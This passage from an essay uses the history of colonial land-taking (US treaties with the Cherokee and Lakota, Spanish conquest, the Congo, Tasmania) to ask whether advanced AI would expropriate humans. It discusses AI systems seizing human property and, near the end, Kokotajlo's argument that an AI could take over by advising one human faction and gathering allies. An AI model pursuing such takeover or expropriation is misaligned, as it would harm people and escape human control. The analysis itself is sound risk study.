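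Treaty prices and terms followed the balance of strength. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains describes early treaties as a practical alternative to wars that neither colonising power could win, and the land trade after 1812 as a buyer's market. Wood's thesis *The elasticity of force* (1992) concludes that the government used its military superiority to pay less. Arthur Spirling (2014) reached a similar result in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*. For *U.S. treaty making with American Indians*, he digitised almost 600 treaties and agreements and used a computer to arrange them by similarity of wording. The main difference he found was in how harsh their terms on land and resources were. The terms grew worse for Native nations over the nineteenth century as the United States grew stronger, and changes in the formal procedure for making treaties had little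 effect.

A signature on a treaty is weak evidence that a nation sold its land freely. The treaties ranged from fair purchases to something close to theft, and the Cherokee signed both kinds.

### The Cherokee

The Cherokee lived in the southern Appalachians, on land that Georgia, Tennessee, North Carolina and later Alabama also claimed. In the 1785 Treaty of Hopewell, the United States agreed that any American who settled on Cherokee land and did not leave within six months would lose US protection, and that the Cherokee could punish him as they pleased. In the 1791 Treaty of Holston, the United States "solemnly" guaranteed the Cherokee all the land they had not ceded and promised them farming tools so that they would become herdsmen and cultivators.

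In 1802 Georgia gave up its claim to what became Alabama and Mississippi. In return, Jefferson's government agreed to pay the state $1.25 million and promised to buy out the remaining Native land within its borders as soon as it could do so peaceably and on reasonable terms. That promise was compatible with the federal guarantee to the Cherokee only as long as they were willing to sell.

The Cherokee sold a great deal of land, and by 1819 they had given up most of their territory. They also did what American officials had urged. They ploughed, ran mills and ferries, and printed a newspaper in a script that Sequoyah, a Cherokee, had invented. Some owned Black slaves, as their white neighbours did. In 1827 they adopted a written constitution modelled on that of the United States. By then their leaders had decided to sell no more land.

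Georgia responded by extending its laws over Cherokee country, declaring Cherokee law void and barring Cherokees from testifying against white people. Prospectors found gold there around the same time, and thousands of miners moved in. Andrew Jackson, who became president in 1829, told the Cherokee that he had no power to stop Georgia and that they should move west.

Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in May 1830, with the House approving it by only 102 votes to 97. The act let the president offer Indigenous nations land west of the Mississippi in exchange for their land in the east. It did not authorise anyone to force them out, and it stated that nothing in it permitted the violation of an existing treaty. The pressure to leave came from the states, whose laws made life in the east unbearable for Indigenous people, and from President Andrew Jackson, who refused to protect them from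 those laws.

The Cherokee challenged Georgia's authority over their territory in court. Georgia had sentenced Samuel Worcester, a missionary, to four years' hard labour for living among them without a state licence. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court ruled that the Cherokee were a distinct political community under federal protection, and that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. Although the Cherokee had won on nearly every point, Georgia ignored the ruling and gave away their farms to its citizens by lottery. President Andrew Jackson wrote to a friend that the decision was stillborn, because the Court could not make Georgia obey. But when South Carolina defied a federal tariff later that year, he threatened to send troops.

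In December 1835, about twenty Cherokees signed a treaty at New Echota that gave up all the nation's eastern land for $5 million and land in what is now Oklahoma. They believed further resistance would destroy their people, but they held no office that entitled them to sign for the nation. The elected chief, John Ross, sent the Senate a protest with more than 15,000 names, from a nation of about 16,500. The Senate ratified the treaty by a single vote.

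Most Cherokees stayed where they were. In May 1838 some 7,000 soldiers and militiamen began taking families from their homes at gunpoint and holding them in stockades, where many died of dysentery and measles that summer. Ross then got permission to organise the journey himself, and most of the nation travelled west through the following winter, many on foot. The usual estimate of 4,000 deaths comes from Elizur Butler, a missionary doctor who went with them and had earlier gone to prison with Worcester. The demographer Russell Thornton has suggested that the figure for the whole removal period may be twice as high.

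The Cherokee had switched from hunting to farming, kept the peace, and won in the U.S. Supreme Court, but they had no way to punish anyone in power for ignoring the ruling.

### When the government fought and when it bargained

In *Raid or Trade?*, the economists Anderson and McChesney (1994) tried to explain such choices across the whole frontier. They asked why settlers and Native nations fought at all when both sides could usually have gained by agreeing on a price, as in the theory of war that Goldstein applies to AI.

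An example with invented numbers shows how their answer works. Suppose a valley is worth 100 to settlers, and driving out its inhabitants with a volunteer militia would cost the settlers 60 in money and lives. A war they were sure to win would leave them with 40, so they would rather buy at any price below 60. Suppose also that the inhabitants think they have some chance of holding the valley and will not sell for less than 20. Any price between 20 and 60 then suits both sides better than war. If better weapons cut the cost of fighting to 25, the two sides can still agree, but only on a price between 20 and 25. But if the federal army does the fighting and taxpayers elsewhere bear most of the cost, the war may cost the settlers only 5. They will then offer no more than 5, the inhabitants will refuse, and the settlers will ask Washington for a war, even though buying the valley would have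 been better for the country as a whole.

The data broadly fit this story. Truth on the Market's summary of *Raid or Trade?* reports that treaties were frequent and battles rare until about 1830. Reason, in *The War-Treaty Ratio*, quotes the journalist John Tierney's account of the same figures, in which treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, battles outnumbered treaties over the next thirty years, and after the Civil War battles rose sharply while treaties stopped. Anderson and McChesney attribute much of the change to the standing army that grew out of the Mexican War of the 1840s and grew again in the Civil War, because full-time officers needed campaigns for promotion and the War Department needed them to justify its budget. Birzer (2017), in *Terry Anderson's SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)*, quotes a statistical estimate from Anderson's later book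 that the Mexican War added almost 11 battles a year and the Civil War about 25.

It is hard to show that the army caused these jumps, because a before-and-after comparison also captures other changes from the same years. The Mexican War added a vast territory full of nations that the United States had never dealt with, and the Civil War years brought the Homestead Act, which offered settlers almost free land, and the first transcontinental railway. The count of battles is also incomplete. Jeffrey Friedman (2014) points out that many small fights have presumably gone unrecorded, and such fights would have been most common where settlers did the killing without the army.

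The treaty count has a worse problem because it includes the Treaty of New Echota. The 1830s look like a decade of bargaining in these figures because they count signed removal treaties regardless of how the government obtained them. A rising ratio of battles to treaties is therefore clearer evidence of a change in method than of a decline in respect for Native rights.

Anderson and McChesney also argue that clear ownership encourages bargaining. *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, in The American Conservative, explains that eastern nations farmed land whose boundaries their neighbours recognised, while on the Plains it was harder to say who owned the range of a bison herd. That may well have made some western deals harder to reach. But unclear ownership does not explain the treatment of the Cherokee, whose boundaries surveyors and the Supreme Court had made clear.

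*European Recessions and Native American Conflict* (Del Angel, Hess and Weidenmier, 2022) tests a rival explanation, that settlers caused conflict where railways could carry immigrants into Native territory. It uses monthly data from six western military departments from 1869 to 1890. Since peace on the frontier might attract immigrants, the study used only the part of immigration predicted by recessions in Britain. Fighting with deaths occurred in 21 percent of the months, and a typical rise in the combined measure of immigration and railways added about 10 percentage points to that. The size of the army made no large difference.

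The study covers only years in which the large army already existed, so it can't show the effect of creating that army. The depression of the 1870s also hit both Britain and the United States, and may have affected the frontier in ways other than through immigration. Even so, the result fits the earlier history well. Settlers came onto treaty land by train in the 1870s, much as they had on foot in the 1780s, when the government failed to stop them.

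### The Lakota and the Black Hills

In the 1860s the Lakota, the western branch of the people Americans called the Sioux, could still win a war against the United States. From 1866 to 1868 they attacked the forts along the Bozeman Trail, a road to the Montana goldfields that ran through land where they and their allies hunted, until the army gave up. In the treaty signed at Fort Laramie in 1868, the United States agreed to abandon the forts. It also set aside all of present-day South Dakota west of the Missouri River, including the Black Hills, for the "absolute and undisturbed use" of the Sioux, and promised to keep others out. No later sale of the land would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult Sioux men signed it.

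Lakota victories were only part of the reason the government gave up the trail. Del Angel and colleagues note that new railways had made it largely unnecessary.

In 1874 Lieutenant Colonel George Custer led about a thousand men into the Black Hills and reported gold. The army at first turned miners back, and in 1875 the government offered $6 million for the hills, but the Lakota refused. That November President Ulysses Grant and his advisers decided to keep the ban on miners but stop enforcing it, and thousands of miners came. The government also ordered all Lakota living off the reservation to report to its agents by the end of January, in midwinter, and went to war with those who did not.

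The Lakota and Cheyenne killed Custer and more than 200 of his men at the Little Bighorn in June 1876. In August, Congress voted to cut off the Sioux's food unless they gave up the Black Hills. The Sioux depended on these rations because the bison were disappearing and the army was confiscating their guns and horses. The government's treaty obligation to feed them had already expired. Commissioners took the demand from agency to agency and collected signatures from about a tenth of the adult men. Congress enacted the agreement anyway in February 1877.

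The government could break its promise in the Black Hills just by no longer turning miners away, without sending any soldiers. A weaker party can lose promised protection through the stronger party's inaction, which is much harder to prove or punish than an invasion. The same difficulty would arise if one AI system promised to leave people's property alone and others had not. The promise would do little to protect that property unless the first system was able and willing to restrain the others.

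### Abrogation becomes lawful

Congress ended treaty-making with tribes in 1871. Only the Senate ratified treaties, and the House of Representatives disliked paying for promises it had no say in, so it forced through a rule that the United States would no longer recognise any tribe as an independent nation with which it could make a treaty. Congress agreed to honour about 368 earlier treaties, according to the article *1871* in American Indian magazine. Federal commissioners kept negotiating written agreements with tribes, which both houses then had to approve.

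It was still unclear whether Congress could cancel an old treaty on its own, which lawyers call abrogation. The Supreme Court settled that in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903). In an 1867 treaty, the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache had secured a reservation in what is now Oklahoma. As with the Lakota, none of the land could be sold without the signatures of three-quarters of the adult men. In 1892 commissioners came back with signatures for a sale. Many of the signers said interpreters had misled them, and the tribes argued that too few men had signed in any case. Congress changed the terms and approved the sale in 1900, and Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued.

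The Court ruled against him without deciding whether there had been fraud. The justices held that Congress had full power over tribal affairs, including the power to abrogate a treaty. They presumed that Congress had acted in good faith and refused to look into its motives. By then the government had handed out much of the land to settlers by lottery.

Congress can override treaties with foreign countries in the same way, as the Court had said in earlier cases. But if Congress breaks a treaty with France, France can retaliate with tariffs or harsher measures. The Kiowa's only recourse was to sue, and the Court had just declined to examine their complaint.

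The Kiowa sale was part of a wider policy called allotment. Under the Dawes Act of 1887, the government divided reservations into private farms, usually 160 acres for the head of a family and less for others, and opened much of the remaining "surplus" land to settlers. Some supporters simply wanted the land. Others, including the act's sponsor, Senator Henry Dawes, thought private farming would save Native people from poverty and dependence. American Heritage quotes his promise that the Indian "shall be one of us."

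Native nations held about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the allotment policy. Roughly two-thirds of the loss came through cessions of surplus and other land. Much of the rest was lost after individual owners received full title, because they could then sell the land, be swindled out of it or lose it for unpaid taxes. Property rights under the stronger party's law did little to protect people who had been pushed into that system poor and with little control over its rules.

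The Lakota spent decades suing over the Black Hills. In 1980, in *United States v. Sioux Nation*, the Supreme Court agreed with them by eight votes to one. It held that the government had taken the hills without fair payment and that courts need not presume Congress had acted in good faith, as they had in *Lone Wolf*. But the Court did not question Congress's power to break the treaty, and the remedy was money. The award was roughly $105 million, which was the hills' 1877 value of $17.1 million plus 103 years of simple interest at 5 percent a year.

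The Lakota refused the money because they wanted the land, and taking payment would have meant accepting the sale. The fund has since grown to more than $1 billion, although Lakota reservations are among the poorest places in the country. Tribes have had more success in court with other treaty rights, such as fishing, but the Lakota have not regained the Black Hills.

### How much was lost

Farrell, Burow and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples*, measured the overall loss of land by comparing each tribe's earliest documented land with its present land in the contiguous United States. They documented a Native presence on about 7 million square kilometres in the past and a recognised one on about 427,000 today, a fall of 93.9 percent. Many areas were home to more than one tribe, and counting those areas once for each tribe gives a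 fall of 98.9 percent.

Of the tribes in the historical records, 42.1 percent have no land today that the federal government or a state recognises. Tribes that still have land hold an average of 2.6 percent of their original area, and the median is 0.4 percent. Their present lands are an average of 239 kilometres from their original ones. The present lands are also hotter and drier, and 19 percent less likely to lie over rock basins that can hold oil and gas.

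The percentages are approximate. Farrell and colleagues credited a tribe with a whole county in the past if it had land anywhere in it, but used much finer boundaries for the present, which exaggerates the loss. They also understated the loss by using sources that leave out some historical land and by counting large statistical areas in Oklahoma as present tribal land, even though most of the land in those areas belongs to other people. Because they did not separate fair purchases from forced sales and seizures, their numbers don't measure how much land Native nations lost through broken promises.

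### Whether breaking the treaties paid

The American record is one of the strongest cases for expecting AI to expropriate people, meaning to take their property without free consent or fair payment. Guive Assadi accepts that the American conquest came closer than most to total expropriation, which leaves the owners with nothing. But he argues that it was a mistake even for American interests, and so a poor guide to an AI that pursues its goals efficiently. He thinks Jefferson had a better plan, in which Native nations would take up modern farming and need far less land, so the United States could acquire the rest without ruining them. In his view, this was working with the Cherokee until Jackson abandoned it, out of racism and because the government lacked the police to keep settlers out. Other nations then had less reason to trust American offers, which made later wars longer and more expensive.

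In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Assadi calls Jefferson's plan a "semi-coerced sale" that might have left Native nations with about a tenth of their land. He thinks it was economically rational but does not claim it was just. So even in the favourable precedent, the weaker party loses most of what it has.

Removal was expensive. The Seminole of Florida fought it from 1835 to 1842 in a war that killed about 1,500 American soldiers and cost perhaps $30 million to $40 million. Jackson's biographer Robert Remini estimated that the government acquired about 100 million acres from Native nations during Jackson's presidency, in exchange for about $68 million and 32 million acres in the west. That is 68 cents an acre, or about a dollar with the Seminole war added, when the government's minimum price for public land was $1.25. The comparison is crude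 because it leaves out the western land, assumes that all the eastern land would sell, and ignores what planters gained by growing cotton on it. Still, it gives little support to the idea that the United States clearly lost money on removal.

Assadi could answer that the proper comparison is with Jefferson's policy, which might have got most of the land for less. The Cherokee, however, had stopped selling. Jefferson had expected tribes to sell land once they took up farming, but farming gave the Cherokee orchards, mills and houses to lose. Jefferson had also promised Georgia that the government would buy them out, and had suggested driving tribes across the Mississippi if they went to war. Jackson's policy was much harsher, but it drew on ideas that Jefferson had put in writing.

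The claim about police is partly right, since Harmar's failed evictions show how hard it was for a small army to guard a long frontier. By 1838, however, the government could find 7,000 men to remove the Cherokee, and it could have used some of them against trespassers instead. It didn't because the president did not want to and voters would not have supported him if he had.

Losing the trust of Native nations did the federal government less visible harm than one would expect. Between 1853 and 1856, less than twenty years after the Cherokee removal, it concluded 52 more treaties with other nations and gained about 174 million acres. Many Native leaders in the West had good reason to distrust the government, and some fought partly for that reason, but a bad reputation does a buyer little harm when the sellers have nobody else to deal with. The broken treaties also did not noticeably weaken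 settlers' confidence in their own land titles. Assadi's argument depends on onlookers who fear that they will be next and can do something about it. Other tribes had that fear but were steadily less able to act on it, and settlers had no reason to be afraid.

His strongest argument is that settlers and Georgia's politicians could gain from breaking a treaty even if the country as a whole lost by it, as in the example of the valley. Removal is therefore consistent with rational choices by the people who pushed for it. An AI system could face a similar temptation if it could gain by taking people's property while other AIs bore most of the losses.

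Filan raises a different worry, that property rights are hard to restore once someone has broken them. He imagines many AI systems for which taking human property would be a bad idea, each with perhaps a 0.5 percent chance of doing it anyway. Once one does, the others have less reason to hold back. If 100 such systems decided independently, the chance that at least one would take property would be about 39 percent. Assadi agrees that this is concerning but suggests that AIs might police one another, as he thinks the United States should have policed the settlers on Cherokee land. Filan replies that it would have been hard for the United States to police President Andrew Jackson.

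The later history of the Cherokee fits Filan's worry. In the Treaty of New Echota, the United States promised that no state or territory would ever include their new land without their consent. Congress imposed allotment in 1898 over their government's objections, and in 1907 their land became part of the state of Oklahoma. Settlers wanted this land too, so the second breach might have happened without the first. The link between earlier and later breaches is more direct in the courts. In *Lone Wolf*, the justices justified Congress's power to abrogate treaties partly by citing earlier cases in which the Court had let Congress override them, and government lawyers cited *Lone Wolf* for decades afterwards.

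## What colonial powers took and what they left

The United States wanted Native nations' land and left them very little of it. Other conquerors left the people they defeated most of their fields, and sometimes kept local rulers in office for generations. Much of the difference came from whether the conqueror wanted workers, taxes or the land itself. Most wanted some mixture of the three, and the mixture changed over time.

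### The conquests of Mexico and Peru

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 Spaniards. The Aztec empire, ruled from the island city of Tenochtitlan, had several million subjects, many of whom resented paying it tribute. Cortés found allies in Tlaxcala, a state that had fought the Aztecs for decades, and took the emperor Moctezuma hostage. The Aztecs drove the Spaniards out in 1520, but smallpox reached the city that autumn. Tenochtitlan fell in August 1521 to an army of about 1,000 Spaniards and tens of thousands of Indigenous allies.

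Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men, just after an epidemic and a civil war. He ambushed the emperor Atahualpa, collected an enormous ransom in gold and silver, and executed him anyway. Pizarro then ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca, who rebelled in 1536 and nearly retook the capital. The last independent Inca stronghold fell in 1572.

### Conquest for labour

Few of the conquerors meant to farm the land themselves. The Spanish crown rewarded them with *encomiendas*, which gave each holder the right to collect tribute and labour from the people of certain towns. In return, he was supposed to protect them and have them taught Christianity. The grant did not legally include land. His income lasted only as long as the towns had people, so he had some reason to keep them alive.

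On Hispaniola, the island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic now share, the Spanish colonists' need for workers did not give them enough reason to keep those workers alive. They had been forcing people there to dig for gold since the 1490s. Estimates of the population in 1492 run from about 100,000 to several million. Spanish officials counted roughly 60,000 people in 1508 and 26,000 in 1514. The first recorded smallpox outbreak came in December 1518, so smallpox cannot explain that fall. Overwork, hunger and violence are the likelier causes, perhaps along with earlier infections. As their workers died, the colonists raided the Bahamas for more, and because they could replace workers cheaply, they gained little by keeping them alive.

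On the mainland, disease killed far more people than Spanish weapons did. Central Mexico had between 5 and 25 million people in 1519 and between 1 and 1.5 million by the early seventeenth century. The 1519 range is so wide because historians have to estimate it from tribute lists and eyewitness guesses. The worst losses came in epidemics that began in 1520, 1545 and 1576. The historian Noble David Cook estimated that the population of what is now Peru fell from about 9 million to 600,000 in the century after 1520. Forced labour made the epidemics deadlier, because exhausted and hungry people die more easily. Nobody can say exactly how many deaths it added.

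The best-known case of forced labour was at Potosí, a mountain of silver ore in today's Bolivia. In the 1570s the viceroy Francisco de Toledo ordered villages across the highlands to send about a seventh of their adult men to work there each year, some 13,500 in all. He adapted this draft, the *mita*, from an Inca one, and it lasted until 1812. Men died in rockfalls and from dust and mercury, and families fled to districts outside the draft. No records support the often-repeated total of eight million deaths.

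Officials discouraged large Spanish estates in the districts where the labour draft supplied the mines, because estate owners would have competed for the same workers. As a result, villages there kept more of their common land. But when the economist Melissa Dell compared households on either side of the draft's old boundary, she found that those inside it were still about a quarter poorer in 2001.

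The Congo Free State was the personal colony of Leopold II, king of the Belgians, from 1885 to 1908. His government claimed all land outside villages and their fields, including the wild rubber in the forests. When demand for tyres raised the price of rubber in the 1890s, his agents set each village a quota. They held women hostage until the men delivered it, and soldiers killed people in villages that fell short. The soldiers had to bring back a severed hand for each cartridge they used, and sometimes cut hands from living people.

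People under Leopold's rule could not protect themselves by leaving rubber in the forest, as villagers in nearby Angola had done, because his army stayed and could force them to collect it. Leopold needed their labour, but his agents had little reason to care about their future. The agents earned commissions on the rubber they delivered and soon went home. The wild vines were also running out, and plantations in Asia would soon produce cheaper rubber.

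Nobody took a census before the 1920s. Estimates of the population loss range from about 1 million to 10 million or more. They include deaths from sleeping sickness, smallpox and hunger, as well as a drop in births. There is no reliable count of the people soldiers killed. A campaign in Britain and the United States eventually pushed the Belgian parliament to take the colony from the king.

### Spain tries to restrain its colonists

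Spain's government tried to stop some of the abuse in the Americas. The priest Bartolomé de las Casas gave up his encomienda in Cuba in 1514 and spent the next fifty years arguing that Indigenous people were free subjects of the crown. For a time he proposed bringing in enslaved Africans instead, which he later regretted. He blamed Spanish cruelty for more than 12 million deaths, most of which historians would now attribute to disease.

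In November 1542 Charles V issued the New Laws, which Las Casas had helped to bring about. They banned any further enslavement of Indigenous people and any new grants of encomiendas. They also took existing encomiendas away from officials and clergy, and returned the rest to the crown when their holders died. Charles had selfish reasons as well as moral ones. He did not want a hereditary nobility to develop overseas, and the crown lost tribute when Indigenous people died.

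The colonists refused to obey. Blasco Núñez Vela, the viceroy Charles sent to Peru, insisted on enforcing the laws in full. Pizarro's brother Gonzalo raised an army of encomienda holders, who defeated and beheaded the viceroy in January 1546. In Mexico, the official who brought the laws suspended the most disputed parts after seeing how angry the colonists were. Charles had already repealed the ban on inheriting encomiendas in October 1545. His next envoy to Peru defeated Gonzalo in 1548, partly by winning over his followers with pardons and news of the repeal. The envoy then gave encomiendas to men who had changed sides.

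Charles was the most powerful ruler in Europe, but his orders took months to reach Peru, and the only people there who could enforce them stood to lose by them. He also needed the colonists to keep sending silver. The ban on slavery did survive, and courts in Spain and Mexico used it to free several thousand people. In 1549 the crown also forbade encomienda holders to demand labour in place of tribute. Officials then met the demand for workers by drafting them directly, including at Potosí.

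### Conquest for taxes

After conquering Mexico, Spain let local nobles keep their rank if they were useful, for example in collecting revenue, because they already knew who owed what. Cortés gave Moctezuma's daughter Isabel a large encomienda of her own, and one of her brothers founded a line of Spanish counts. Mexico kept paying pensions to Moctezuma's heirs until 1934. In his interview with Filan, Assadi uses the family as an example of conquest without total expropriation, and suggests that Spain kept them on because it made the country easier to run. He leaves out Cuauhtémoc, the last emperor, who was more likely to help a rebellion than to help Spain. Cortés tortured him for gold and hanged him in 1525.

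Tlaxcala did better than most Mexican towns. It kept its own council and much of its land, and no private colonist held it in encomienda. It defended these privileges by sending delegations to remind the king that Tlaxcalans had helped Spain win Mexico. The Tlaxcalans also said that Cortés had promised them freedom from tribute, but they had to deliver maize every year.

Assadi's most striking example comes from the Mongol conquest of northern China, after which some Mongol leaders proposed clearing out the farmers and turning the country into pasture. Yelü Chucai, an adviser to the khan, replied that taxing the same land would bring in huge amounts of silver, silk and grain every year, and the khan let him try. Assadi attributes the story to the Mongols' own chronicle, but it comes from Chinese accounts of Yelü's life, which may flatter him. If the story is roughly true, millions of people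 kept their farms because the khan could collect more by taxing them than by using their land as pasture.

In British India, princes still governed about 565 states in 1947, with around two-fifths of the land and a quarter of the people. A century earlier, the East India Company had been annexing states whose rulers died without a natural heir. Britain ended that policy after the rebellion of 1857. Several large states, including Hyderabad, had stayed loyal, and the governor-general, Lord Canning, compared them to a breakwater that had kept the wave from sweeping the British away. From then on, Britain treated the princes as allies worth keeping.

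Assadi points out that Hyderabad's royal family lost its state only in 1948, after the British had left. India's army took it, though the ruler kept his title and a large allowance. The new constitution guaranteed such payments to the princes in return for their joining India. Parliament abolished the payments in 1971, when the princes had little left to offer and many voters thought hereditary privilege had no place in a democracy.

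Ruling through princes did less for the people who paid the taxes. The East India Company took over Bengal's revenue in 1765 and left farmers on their land because it wanted their taxes. A famine struck in 1769 and 1770. Warren Hastings, the new governor, reported in 1772 that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, but that the Company had collected more in 1771 than in 1768. Some historians think he greatly exaggerated the deaths, but the Company had kept up its revenue by force, making survivors pay for neighbours who had died or fled.

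### Conquest for land

In 1803, Britain founded a colony on Tasmania, then called Van Diemen's Land. The island's Aboriginal people, the palawa, had lived there for at least 40,000 years. Rising seas had cut them off from the Australian mainland 12,000 years before the colony.

*Estimating early contact-era populations for lutruwita (Tasmania)* (Byard and Maxwell-Stewart, 2024) explains what drew the settlers. For generations the palawa had lit low, controlled fires to keep grassland open for the animals they hunted. This made their land more attractive to settlers, who could plough it or put sheep on it without clearing any trees, so the crown seized it and granted it to colonists with capital. Britain also sent the island at least 73,500 convicts over fifty years, which gave those colonists cheap labour and left them little need for the palawa as workers.

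Fighting grew worse in the 1820s as flocks spread across the hunting grounds. Palawa fighters raided shepherds' huts, and after 1827 they increasingly took flour, a sign that they were going hungry. Governor George Arthur declared martial law in November 1828. In the spring of 1830 more than 2,200 soldiers, settlers and convicts swept across the settled districts in a long line and captured two people. George Augustus Robinson, a builder turned missionary, did far more to end the war. He travelled the island with palawa companions and persuaded most of the survivors to give themselves up. The colony sent them to small islands and finally to Wybalenna, a settlement on Flinders Island.

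Guesses at the original population range from 800 to 20,000. Byard and Maxwell-Stewart work backwards from the at least 311 people known to have been alive in January 1831. In their simplest model, a population of 100 in the 1790s loses 30 by 1830 because venereal disease reduces births, 27 to lung disease, and 35 to war and the loss of food and land, which leaves 8. If 311 people were 8 percent of the original population, that population was about 3,850. Allowing for earlier disease and for survivors missing from the records raises the estimate to as high as 12,100.

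One study of Tasmania estimates about 800 violent deaths among the palawa, assuming four for each of the roughly 200 colonists who died. That equals between 7 and 23 percent of the fall in population, depending on the model. The share due to disease is less certain than it may appear, because the study assumed that the average death rate in five recorded outbreaks, 27 percent, applied to the whole island. The historian Rebe Taylor, in *Genocide in Van Diemen's Land (Tasmania), 1803-1876*, is more cautious. She estimates that the population fell from about 6,000 to just over 100 by 1835, and considers the effect of disease possibly large but mostly unknown, whereas the violence is well documented.

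The causes also overlap. Sealers and stockmen who abducted women helped spread venereal disease, and people driven off their hunting grounds were less able to survive an infection. Colonists could cause most of these deaths without intending them.

Wybalenna was deadly too. From 1832 to 1841, by Byard and Maxwell-Stewart's count, 161 people died there and only seven babies lived to their first birthday. Sources differ on how many people the colony exiled. The National Museum of Australia's *Residence of the Aborigines, Flinders Island, by John Skinner Prout, 1846* puts the number at 134, but Byard and Maxwell-Stewart can trace 233 arrivals. Forty-seven people remained when the settlement closed in 1847.

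### Was there anyone to negotiate with?

Guive Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which total expropriation benefited the conqueror. In his account, the technology gap was enormous, and negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with.

In his journal for August 1831, George Augustus Robinson records telling Mannalargenna, a leader from north-east Tasmania, that if his people stopped attacking settlers, they could stay in their own districts and the government would feed and protect them. Mannalargenna died in exile at Wybalenna four years later. In their 1846 *Petition to Her Majesty Queen Victoria*, Walter George Arthur and seven other men at Wybalenna insisted that "we were not taken Prisoners but freely gave up our Country" to the governor. They wrote that Robinson and the governor had made an agreement with them, and that they had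 kept their part of it. The Aboriginal Land Council of Tasmania's *Wybalenna* gives the community's own account, in which the colony promised to care for people until it was time to go home. It also reports that colonists rounded up many of them at gunpoint.

No written treaty exists, and historians argue about what to call the agreement. Henry Reynolds treats it as a treaty whose spirit the government failed to honour. Keith Windschuttle, according to *Noted works* (2014), a review of writing on the war, thinks the Tasmanians could not have made a treaty because they had no concept of owning land. But Governor Arthur later called it a fatal error that the first settlers had not made a treaty, so he evidently thought the Tasmanians could have made one.

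Assadi also told Filan that the Tasmanians are "basically extinct", apart from a small population descended from Aboriginal women and sealers. The Land Council traces today's community to about nine women who survived the war, some of whom sealers had taken to the Bass Strait islands. Members of that community now own Wybalenna and have rebuilt a language, palawa kani, from what survived of the original languages. The British had declared Aboriginal Tasmanians extinct by 1876, which suited the government because it held their land. Less than 1 percent of Tasmania has returned to Aboriginal ownership. NITV's *A historic vote could start Tasmania's first handback of local government land* (July 2026) reported that Hobart's council was about to vote on whether to support returning 4.9 hectares of a 230-hectare park.

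Assadi is right that the palawa lost nearly all their land, though if they could negotiate, and did, Tasmania is a more worrying precedent than he suggests. People will be able to talk to AI, which is one of the main reasons to think they would fare better than ants. But the palawa could talk to Robinson, and his promises helped to remove them from the island.

### Wolfe's thesis

The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe offers a general explanation for cases like this in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006). He argues that settlers come to stay and need the original inhabitants' land, so they try to dissolve the existing society and build a new one in its place. He calls this a logic of elimination and distinguishes it from genocide, because settlers can also eliminate a people by driving them out, breaking up their common land, or raising their children as members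 of the settler society. According to a summary in the journal *Historical Materialism*, his followers say settler colonies differ from other colonies because settlers want land rather than labour, and so remove people rather than enslave them.

Wolfe's best evidence is the way the United States classified people by ancestry. Slave owners gained from having more slaves, and Americans came to count anyone with a Black ancestor as Black. Each recognised Indian was a possible claimant to land, and officials often treated people of mixed descent as no longer fully Indian. These opposite rules make sense if White Americans wanted labour from one group and land from the other. They are hard to explain by prejudice alone, because White Americans considered both groups inferior.

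Wolfe also explains how removal can happen without a plan. In *Australia Day*, he follows the historian James Boyce in arguing that no law ordered the takeover of Australia. Officials set limits on settlement and then ignored the squatters who crossed them, much as President Grant did in the Black Hills.

Tasmania and the removal of the Cherokee fit the thesis well, and Tasmania also allows a small test of it, because sealers and colonists there wanted different things. Sealers in Bass Strait wanted Aboriginal women as sexual partners and for their skill at hunting seals and catching seabirds, and they kept these women alive in conditions close to slavery. On the main island, where colonists wanted pasture, almost no Aboriginal people survived as part of a free community.

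Spanish America fits the thesis less well. Colonists there took more and more land for estates as the Indigenous population fell, but they still needed Indigenous people to work it, and many villages survived. Newcomers who want land seem to remove the people living on it mainly when they can get labour elsewhere, as Tasmania's settlers could from convicts. The thesis also allows for conquerors harming people whose labour they want, as happened in Hispaniola and the Congo.

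A weakness of the thesis is that "elimination" covers so much. If it includes both killing people and giving them citizenship, it is hard to think of a settler policy that would be evidence against the thesis. For someone asking how an AI would treat people, the difference between those two outcomes matters more than anything they have in common.

### The conquistadors as a precedent for AI

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses the Spanish conquests to argue that an AI could take over the world without godlike technology. Its third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who had seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513. Each man started with a tiny share of the region's resources, knew little about it, and had rivals on his own side. Their weapons were better than their enemies', but not overwhelmingly so. Kokotajlo thinks they overcame their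 disadvantages with strategy and diplomacy learned from earlier conquests.

In a talk published as *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as largely a matter of convincing people to obey you, with each victory bringing allies for the next. He suggests that an AI might begin by advising one human faction, help it win, and end up in charge of it.

In Mexico, Cortés's 500 men conquered an empire by joining a war that other people had reasons to fight. In the final siege, he had at least 80 allied warriors for every Spaniard. Spain later broke its agreements with many of those allies.

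Disease is a harder problem for the argument, because epidemics weakened both the Aztecs and the Incas. Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, at first cautioned that such conquests may need a time of chaos, but he withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. Afonso had no help from disease, but he took ports rather than empires, and he failed to capture Aden, which guarded the way into the Red Sea.

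Kokotajlo denies that he picked unusual cases, noting that the Aztec and Inca empires were the largest in the Americas. But large empires may have been easier to take, because a conqueror could capture the ruler and give orders through him. The Mapuche had no single ruler and held Spain off for centuries, and the last independent Maya kingdom didn't fall until 1697. About 300 men marched inland with Pánfilo de Narváez in Florida in 1528, and four survived. A commenter on the talk points out that in Mexico the Spaniards at first spoke none of the languages, and relied on local nobles and existing tribute systems. If this pattern holds, the easiest societies for an AI to take over would be those that already run through a few central institutions.

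Assadi replies that conquerors rarely took everything, but that is about what happens after a conquest. An AI could win power as Cortés did and then leave people as much as Spain left Tlaxcala, or as little as Britain left the palawa.

### What an AI would want

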